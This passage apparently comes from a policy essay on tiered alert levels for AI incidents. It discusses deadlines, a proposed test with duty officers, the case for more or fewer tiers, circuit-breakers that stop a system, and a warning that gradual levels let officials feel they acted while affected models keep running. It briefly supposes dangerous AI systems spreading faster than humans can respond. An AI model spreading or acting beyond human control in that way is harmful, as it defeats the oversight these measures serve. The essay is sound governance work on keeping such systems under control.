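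"Prepare" carries the usual risk that people will wait for the next tier before acting. The 12-hour deadline is meant to limit this, because a developer that does nothing in that time moves up a tier automatically. Since "Prepare" imposes little burden, it could lapse after two weeks unless officials renew it. The other two tiers should stay in force until someone has found the cause and checked the repair, with a published date for each review.

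Like the published proposals, this draft is untested. A simple test would be to give duty officers at AI companies and government agencies the facts of the breach day by day, as they emerged. One group would use the Institute's levels and another would use labels with calls to action. Researchers could then compare how far the officers in each group agreed on the tier, what they did and how long they took. One breach is not enough to compare the scales, so the test should also include harmless incidents that look alarming at first.

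### The case for more tiers and the case for fewer

The best argument for more tiers is that different people need different information. A hospital that relies on an AI service needs notice of a shutdown long before a rival developer does, and a foreign ministry mainly needs to know whether other countries are affected. Shared labels can meet most of these needs, with a separate call to action for each audience. Drastic measures against infrastructure, such as shutting down power or communications, are harder to include because they make sense only for a far larger disaster than the one in the example. They need their own threshold and authorisation, and perhaps a fourth alert tier if a government is seriously prepared to use them.

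Analysts also need to track trends, such as when a behaviour once seen only in experiments begins to appear in products, even if nobody has to act that day. The Institute's levels could serve this purpose if they separated the setting of an incident from its severity and included a rule for lowering the level. An AI trend scale kept separate from the response, like Britain's terrorism threat levels, could have six levels without forcing anyone to choose among six responses.

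The argument for fewer tiers is mostly about time. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that AI systems act faster than people can respond, and that by level 4 a dangerous system may already be in wide use. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. A committee that knew about the attack from the start but needed a day to agree on each step would have reached the third tier at about the time the attack ended. Officials should therefore be free to skip tiers, and developers should be able to stop a system without waiting for a declaration. For the fastest incidents, only a circuit-breaker with a single threshold can work.

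Gradual tiers can also make a worsening situation easier to accept. Zhang and colleagues report that when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, METR's policy director worried that moving away from "binary thresholds" could allow a "frog-boiling effect". The comment was about capability levels, but the danger is at least as great in an emergency. An official who has raised the alert from "medium" to "high" may feel they have acted, even though every affected model is still running.
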